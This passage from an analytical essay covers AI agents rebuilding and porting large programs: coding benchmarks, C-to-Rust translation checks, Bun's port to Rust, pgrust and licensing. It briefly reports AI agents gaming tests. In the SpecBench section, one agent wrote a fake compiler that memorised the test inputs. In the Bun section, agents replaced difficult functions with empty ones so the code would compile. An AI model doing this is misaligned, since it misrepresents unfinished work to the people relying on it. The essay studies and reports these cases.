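MirrorCode, a benchmark released in June by the research groups Epoch AI and METR, tests whether models can rebuild programs without access to the source code or the web. Epoch AI reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit in 14 hours for $251, and estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Opus 4.7 led the benchmark with 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) quotes an estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Models may have seen some of the original programs in training, but they also rebuilt several that showed no sign of this.

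The results of *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), the source of Luu's Pandoc task, look much less encouraging. Nine models tried to rebuild 200 programs without the source code. In May, no model passed all the hidden tests for any program. Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs.

Effort probably explains part of the difference between the two benchmarks. In ProgramBench, Opus 4.7 used an average of $3.81 and 93 calls per program, although the limit was 1,000 steps. It could also run the original program on any input to see the right answer, so it apparently often stopped when further comparison could still have exposed errors. That supports Luu's view that models don't check their work well by default, at least for models from this spring.

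### A study of programs built from specifications

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring the gap. They gave agents 30 specifications for programs ranging from a 1,500-line JSON parser to a 110,000-line operating-system kernel. Agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that used those features together. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables in one query and group rows in another, while a hidden test did both in the same query. The specifications required everything the hidden tests checked.

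The researchers subtracted each program's pass rate on the hidden tests from its pass rate on the visible ones. An agent that passed 98% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones would have a gap of 38 points. Nearly all agents did very well on the visible tests, but the gaps varied widely:

- Larger programs had larger gaps. The 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size.
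- Stronger models had smaller gaps, though even the strongest had some.
- Giving agents more attempts to improve their programs didn't reliably close the gap.

Zhao and colleagues call the gap a measure of reward hacking, or gaming the tests. One agent did game them, by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. But an agent that tried to make the features work together and failed would get the same score, so the gap is easier to interpret as how much the visible tests overstate a program's quality. Size explains only about a fifth of the variation.

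These results are partly consistent with Luu's account. If the task stays the same, the gap should shrink as models improve. But someone who uses each new model to attempt a program ten times larger could see the gap widen, which would fit Luu's experience.

We shouldn't assume the 27 points would hold for a program the size of Postgres. SpecBench gave agents an average of 59 visible tests, while Malis's agents had more than 46,000 queries, many of which use several features together.

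### A study of translations from C

Someone who translates a C program can test the translation by comparing its output with the original's. In *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, Hassnain (2026) examined how well researchers had done this. He surveyed 34 systems that translate C to Rust with language models. For 11 of them, he could run both the published C and the published Rust, so he gave both versions the same inputs and compared the outputs, ignoring differences on inputs where the C program's behaviour was undefined.

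All eleven had published faulty translations. He found 160 defects in 126 translations, and 93 of the defects caused wrong answers or crashes on ordinary inputs. One version of `tail`, a standard tool that prints the end of a file, printed the last three lines when asked for the last three bytes.

The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations. For 81 of those, the published check had never compared the two programs on an input that would reveal the fault. In one system, VERT, the Kani test ran the Rust translation on 12 and the reference version on 0 or 1, and never reached the line that compared the results. Kani still reported success. One function that passed was supposed to compute n(2n − 1) but computed n². The formulas give different answers for n = 3 (15 and 9) but the same answers for 0 and 1, so even a working comparison on those values would have missed the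 error.

Checks that compared the full output on suitable inputs did much better. Hassnain found six faulty translations from another system, FLOURINE, but its fuzzer had already rejected all six. The researchers had published the rejected drafts instead of the versions that passed.

Hassnain's results are consistent with Luu's view that checking is a weak point, and they are a good reason to ask whether each of Malis's Kani proofs reaches its comparison. They don't show that the gap is growing. People designed most of these checks, so the mistakes don't all come from the models. Several of the systems also date from 2024 and used much weaker models, and the translations were far smaller than Postgres. Hassnain probably missed some defects, because his own tests caught between 20% and 91% of the bugs he planted in the translations, depending on the system.

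### How to measure the gap

To find out whether the gap is growing, someone would have to measure building and checking separately, on the same tasks, for several generations of models. For building, they could use strong hidden tests to count how many programs of each size a model gets right on its own. For checking, they could give the model a mixture of correct and faulty programs and count the faults it misses and the false alarms it raises. Faults from earlier failed attempts would be better than planted ones, because they are the kind that models make.

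They would also have to decide what "gap" means. Suppose one model can build 10,000-line programs and check 5,000-line programs, each half of the time. If its successor can build 100,000 lines and check 20,000 with the same reliability, the ratio has grown from two to five, and Luu is right. If the successor can instead check 50,000 lines, the ratio is still two, but the difference has grown from 5,000 lines to 50,000, so a programmer might reasonably say that the gap had grown in this case too.

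Luu's published results don't separate how well a model writes software from how well it tests it. GPT-6 Astra's Zstd programs are nearly always correct, but that could be because it tests better or because it makes fewer mistakes in the first place. If he kept the Zstd programs that GPT-5.6 Sol got wrong, he could have Sol and Astra each write tests for them, without help, and count how many of the faulty programs each model's tests catch. That would show how much testing has improved on one task. He could then repeat the comparison on IMAP and Pandoc to see whether the improvement holds for larger programs.

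## Software in use: Bun's port and pgrust's early users

In Luu's experiments, agents only had to pass hidden tests. Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, is the closest comparison to pgrust that has also reached ordinary users. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had AI agents port it from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days, adding about a million lines. By mid-June the Rust version was running inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

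Sumner has a reason to present the port favourably, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and he used an unreleased version of Anthropic's Fable model. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) discloses both facts and describes many of the port's mistakes in detail.

### How Sumner ported Bun

In Zig, as in C, programmers have to free memory themselves, while JavaScript frees it automatically. Bun has to combine the two approaches, and this caused many of its bugs, such as memory that was never freed or was freed twice. Sumner wanted Rust's compiler to catch these mistakes. But Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and he estimated that porting it by hand would take three engineers a year, during which they couldn't fix bugs or add features.

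He and the agents worked in this order:

1. Sumner spent three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the answers into a porting guide.
2. Agents went through every field of every data structure and recorded how long its memory had to last.
3. They translated three files as a trial, then all 1,448, keeping the original structure. Two other agents reviewed each file.
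4. They fixed about 16,000 compiler errors.
5. They ran Bun's tests and fixed the failures.

The reviewers saw only the new code, not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one file, the new code called a C library to close a pipe and then freed the pipe's memory. The library finishes closing pipes a moment later, so the library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again. The code compiled because Rust can't check what a C library does, but a reviewer caught the mistake.

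Up to 64 agents worked at once, and they sometimes interfered with each other. One ran a command that set aside other agents' unfinished work. Others made the code compile by replacing difficult functions with empty ones. Sumner responded by changing the agents' instructions rather than fixing the code by hand.

Sumner's second and fourth steps help explain why he avoided the mismatched types that ended Malis's third attempt. His agents decided how to handle memory before they wrote the code, then had to get all of it compiling together before they could run any tests. Bun also had only about 100 crates to connect.

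Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so the same tests could run on both versions. In the first full automated run, 972 test files failed. Two days later, 23 failed, and on May 14 all the tests passed on all six supported platforms. Sumner says nobody skipped or deleted a test.

The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Gergely notes in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that Anthropic's own cost was lower, and quotes Mitchell Hashimoto, a HashiCorp co-founder, who considers the price an incredible deal. A commenter in a Zig forum thread, *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, objects that the money didn't pay for a finished rewrite, because Bun still has to turn the translated code into idiomatic Rust. In July about 4% of the code was inside unsafe blocks.

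### What Bun's tests missed

By July the team had found and fixed 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version and broke in the port. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Here is a simplified example:

```
Zig:    assert(graph.insertStale(file) == expected)
Rust:   debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file) == expected)
```

The call inside the assertion adds a file to the records Bun uses to reload changed code in a running web page. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the call always runs. Rust removes `debug_assert!` from release builds, along with the call inside it. This broke reloading for some projects, but only in the release builds that users ran.

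Agents porting Postgres were less likely to make this exact mistake, because Postgres's `Assert` also disappears from release builds. But C and Rust differ in other ways, such as what happens when a program divides the smallest integer by -1.

Another regression appeared only at scale. An agent had left a placeholder of 64 where the Zig code used 2,048, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit. A database port could easily contain similar limits that no test reaches.

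### From passing tests to a stable release

Claude Code switched to the Rust version on June 17. Sumner says it started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of Claude Code, along with a Bun version number that didn't yet have a stable release (Willison, 2026). Prisma, a database company, launched a public beta that runs on the port after testing the port for memory leaks and connection failures that the company had run into with the Zig version.

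The stable release, Bun 1.4, came out on August 20, 14 weeks after the port passed all its tests. Sumner had said it would come out on July 7. Just before the release, Piirainen complained in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* of a series of missed dates and more than 5,000 open pull requests. Piirainen had switched all his own development to Bun years earlier. By his count, a bot had made 15,800 commits in the past month and Sumner 790.

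*Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) lists many new features and over 2,900 issues fixed since version 1.3, so the port may not have caused the delay. It also reports that Claude Code's processor use fell by half, but attributes this to changes in memory management and garbage collection rather than to Rust.

The team has kept releasing updates since then. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026), dated October 10, lists fixes for 166 issues. In *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (エンジニアノート, 2026), published in November, a Japanese programmer describes upgrading two small projects. The upgrade broke them in four places, including a function that no longer existed and a configuration file that Bun now read more strictly, and small edits fixed all four. These problems look more like deliberate changes in a new version than translation errors.

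Willison says the port runs on millions of devices through Claude Code, and serious, frequent crashes would be hard to hide at that scale. Bun is therefore good evidence that people can ship a port of this size, at least with a few months of further work.

### Kelley's objections

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, had fallen out with Sumner well before the port. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) admits he hadn't thought the technology was good enough, and writes of Sumner, "But he did it". He disputes several of Sumner's other claims.

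His best objection is to ask why the Zig version had so many bugs if the tests were good enough to justify merging a million lines that nobody had fully read. The 19 regressions show that the tests did miss things. But Sumner needed the tests to show only that the port behaved like the old version, which is easier than showing that either version is correct. He also relied on agent reviewers and compared a lot of the code with the original himself.

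Kelley is probably right that Rust contributed little to Bun's speed. Sumner attributes a 2 to 5% gain to link-time optimisation, which lets the compiler optimise across separately compiled parts of a program. Kelley says Zig has supported this for as long as Bun has existed.

The smaller download is also weak evidence for Rust. By July, Bun's Linux version had shrunk from 88 to 70 megabytes, but only 6.8 of the 18 megabytes saved came from the port itself. Sumner says the Zig code had been too large mainly because it overused a feature that generates code at compile time. Kelley says his team had warned about that for years.

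They also disagree about fuzzing. Sumner writes that Bun's team was already fuzzing the Zig version around the clock, while Kelley says the team told him on calls that it wasn't fuzzing anything. Both could be right if the fuzzing began after those calls.

Sumner's evidence on memory leaks is stronger. When he bundled the same project 2,000 times, the last Zig version used 6.7 gigabytes of memory and the Rust version used 0.6. Rust can free memory automatically when a value is no longer in use. The team had abandoned an earlier attempt to fix these leaks in Zig because it couldn't be confident in the result. Kelley thinks the real remedy is to spend more time finding bugs, like the developers of TigerBeetle, a database written in Zig. Nobody has tested what the same money and AI effort would have achieved on Bun's Zig code.

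### Is Bun a fair comparison for pgrust?

| | Bun | pgrust |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 535,496 lines of Zig by Bun's team | About a million lines of C by Postgres's developers |
| Method | Agents translated each file | c2rust translated each file, then agents rewrote the results |
| Time to pass the tests | 11 days | 13 days for the fourth attempt |
| Cost of AI | $165,000 at list prices | About $100,000 for four attempts, $300,000 by July |
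| Tests | About 60,000, run automatically on six platforms | More than 46,000 queries, with no public automated runs in July |
| Users | Claude Code, Prisma and anyone who updates Bun | Three named early users in October |

Feng calls Bun the "control group" for pgrust and thinks the decisive difference is ownership. Bun's team translated its own program and kept the tests, the users and the responsibility for fixing whatever broke. Malis and Seibel translated Postgres's code and copied its tests, but the developers, users and release process stayed with Postgres.

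Bun's port had 19 regressions, but users could report problems to people who already knew the program, and those people shipped the fixes through the usual updates. Most Claude Code users got the port without choosing it or even knowing about it. Anyone who wants pgrust has to decide to leave Postgres, and will ask who will support the replacement in ten years.

Feng thinks Amazon's Aurora, which is compatible with Postgres, succeeded largely because Amazon stands behind it. He also cites Cloudberry, which former developers of the Postgres-based database Greenplum started in 2022 as its successor. Cloudberry had continuity in both code and people but still had to earn its users' trust.

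A Postgres port would need a longer trial than Bun's even if Postgres's own developers had written it, because lost data is usually harder to recover from than a crash in a JavaScript program. The Bun team has also begun porting other people's software. Version 1.4.3 includes a TypeScript type checker, which the team ported from Microsoft's. Sumner reports that it passes all of TypeScript's conformance tests and runs at least three times as fast as the official checker. For this component, the team, much like Malis, is working from someone else's code and tests and needs to keep up with changes to both.

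Feng wrote in July, before Malis's proofs and fuzzing and before the move to open development, so some of his criticisms are weaker now. Outsiders can follow new work and see how quickly bugs get fixed, and Malis's bug reports put him in regular contact with several Postgres developers. But those developers have no duty to review pgrust, and open development doesn't reveal why other people made certain decisions decades ago.

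In August Malis said pgrust would definitely be ready for production in the near future, and that he wouldn't be spending so much on it otherwise. He gave no date or criteria for deciding when it is ready.

### Where pgrust stands

In the October announcement, Malis thanks three early users, Kanu, PGX and Folio, "for building with pgrust". He doesn't say how much data they keep in it or whether any of them depends on it. His link for Folio leads to a section on local analysis and AI, which suggests that Folio uses pgrust for analysis rather than as its main database. Their use shows that people outside the project find pgrust useful for something, but it isn't much evidence of how reliable pgrust is.

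Malis calls pgrust experimental and tells users to keep standard Postgres as the "source of truth". He recommends trying it on test workloads or on analytical replicas, which are database copies used for reports. If pgrust damages a replica, the owner can make another from the original. A wrong total in a report could still mislead someone, so it makes sense to run important queries on Postgres as well.

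#### Extensions

Many companies can't switch to pgrust yet because they rely on extensions, add-ons that Postgres loads into the server. For example, PostGIS handles maps and distances, and pgvector searches for similar items, often for AI applications. According to malisper.me, pgrust was incompatible with existing extensions in June. According to its README, in July it was also incompatible with the add-ons that let users write database functions in Python, Perl or Tcl. Malis and Seibel had by then ported some of the modules that come with Postgres, twelve by Feng's count. Malis doesn't mention wider support in his October announcement.

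Extensions are difficult to support because they call Postgres's internal functions and use its data structures directly. The c2rust version kept these interfaces, but agents changed many of them in the later rewrite. Postgres also gives each connection its own process, so an extension can safely store one user's settings in a global variable. Because pgrust uses threads, every connection would share that variable, and one user's settings could affect another's queries.

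Malis could build a compatibility layer for C extensions, but it would bring unsafe code back into the server and need constant maintenance. He could also have agents port the extensions. Feng puts pgvector at about 10,000 lines and PostGIS at one to two million, so porting PostGIS could be as big a job as porting Postgres itself. He says there are more than 1,600 extensions, about 500 of them in practical use. Feng expects that AI may soon make even a PostGIS port practical, but someone would still have to maintain it.

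#### Keeping up with Postgres

pgrust set out to match Postgres 18.3, from February. The August update alone fixed 28 security vulnerabilities and over 110 bugs across the supported versions, according to PostgreSQL (2026). Another update followed in November. The PostgreSQL Global Development Group lists a fix there for problems that arise when one session changes a composite type, a kind of record with several fields, while other sessions use data of that type.

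Agents can do much of the work of checking whether pgrust needs each fix. This is easiest where pgrust kept Postgres's files and functions, because a fix to a C function has an obvious place in the Rust code. In the new query engine, or in code that Malis changed for threads, an agent may have to work out what the fix means for a different design. Feng describes the general problem as a contradiction in every fork. There is little reason to fork Postgres without changing it, but each change makes the fork less compatible and gives people who trust Postgres less reason to trust the fork.

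Postgres 19 adds to this work with changes to maintenance, query planning and replication, which InfoQ's *PostgreSQL 19 Released with Online Table Repacking and Query Planning Controls* (2026) describes. Major versions of Postgres can't open each other's data directories, so someone who has upgraded to 19 can't start an 18-compatible pgrust on the same files. Postgres supports each major version for about five years, and version 18 should get fixes until late 2030, so Malis doesn't need to hurry to support 19, but he does need to keep applying the fixes to 18.

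### The licence dispute

Some of the programmers who objected to the AGPL in August worried that its requirement to share source code would extend to their own applications. An application that only sends queries to pgrust is normally a separate program, so the licence shouldn't apply to it. But courts have rarely had to decide what counts as a separate program, which is one reason companies ban the licence.

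Malis chose the AGPL to keep cloud companies from reselling pgrust, and pointed out that MongoDB, CockroachDB and Materialize had moved to even stricter terms. He has offered a commercial licence, which would remove the legal obstacle for a company willing to pay. It probably wouldn't do so for people who rent a managed Postgres database, because their cloud provider would have to make the deal. If Malis accepts code from outside contributors, he will need their permission to license it commercially.

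The missing copyright notices that Feng reported are a separate problem. PostgreSQL's *License* requires the notice and the licence text to "appear in all copies", but not in every file, so one file for the whole project could be enough. The only attribution Feng found is in the test data folder and doesn't clearly cover the translated database. Malis doesn't mention a correction in his October announcement. This matters to commercial customers too, because Malis can't waive a condition set by Postgres's copyright holders.

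The licences also let Malis use new Postgres code if he keeps the notice, but Postgres's developers can't copy pgrust's code into Postgres and distribute it under their permissive licence without permission from whoever holds the rights. It is unclear how much copyright anyone holds in code that agents wrote with little human input.

Even with permission, Postgres developers couldn't paste pgrust's Rust functions into a C program. They would have to translate the code back into C, then review and maintain it. Bug reports and tests are much easier to share, and anyone can reuse a general idea from pgrust, such as collecting statistics on JSONB, by writing a new implementation.

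### Turso's different route

The company Turso is also trying to build a Postgres-compatible database in Rust, but without porting Postgres. It first rewrote SQLite, a small database that runs inside an application's process. SQLite turns each query into a short program for a virtual machine, a software processor with its own simple instructions. Turso plans to translate Postgres queries into programs for the same machine. Antipov (2026), in *После SQLite — PostgreSQL*, reports that Turso wants to do the same for MySQL and Redis.

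With this design, Turso doesn't have to copy Postgres's planner, storage or processes. A whole database can fit in one file, and an application could give each user a separate one. The drawback is reduced compatibility with Postgres. According to *Turso's Postgres Heist* (John and Elley, 2026), from a newsletter for Rust programmers, the company is aiming for a database good enough for people to ship their applications, rather than a complete match.

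If its users only need the right answers, Turso can avoid the problem of mismatched query plans that ended Malis's first version. Turso may suit a new application well, because developers could write the application around the features Turso lacks. A company with years of queries and stored functions would gain more from pgrust's closer match to Postgres, once it trusts pgrust with its data.
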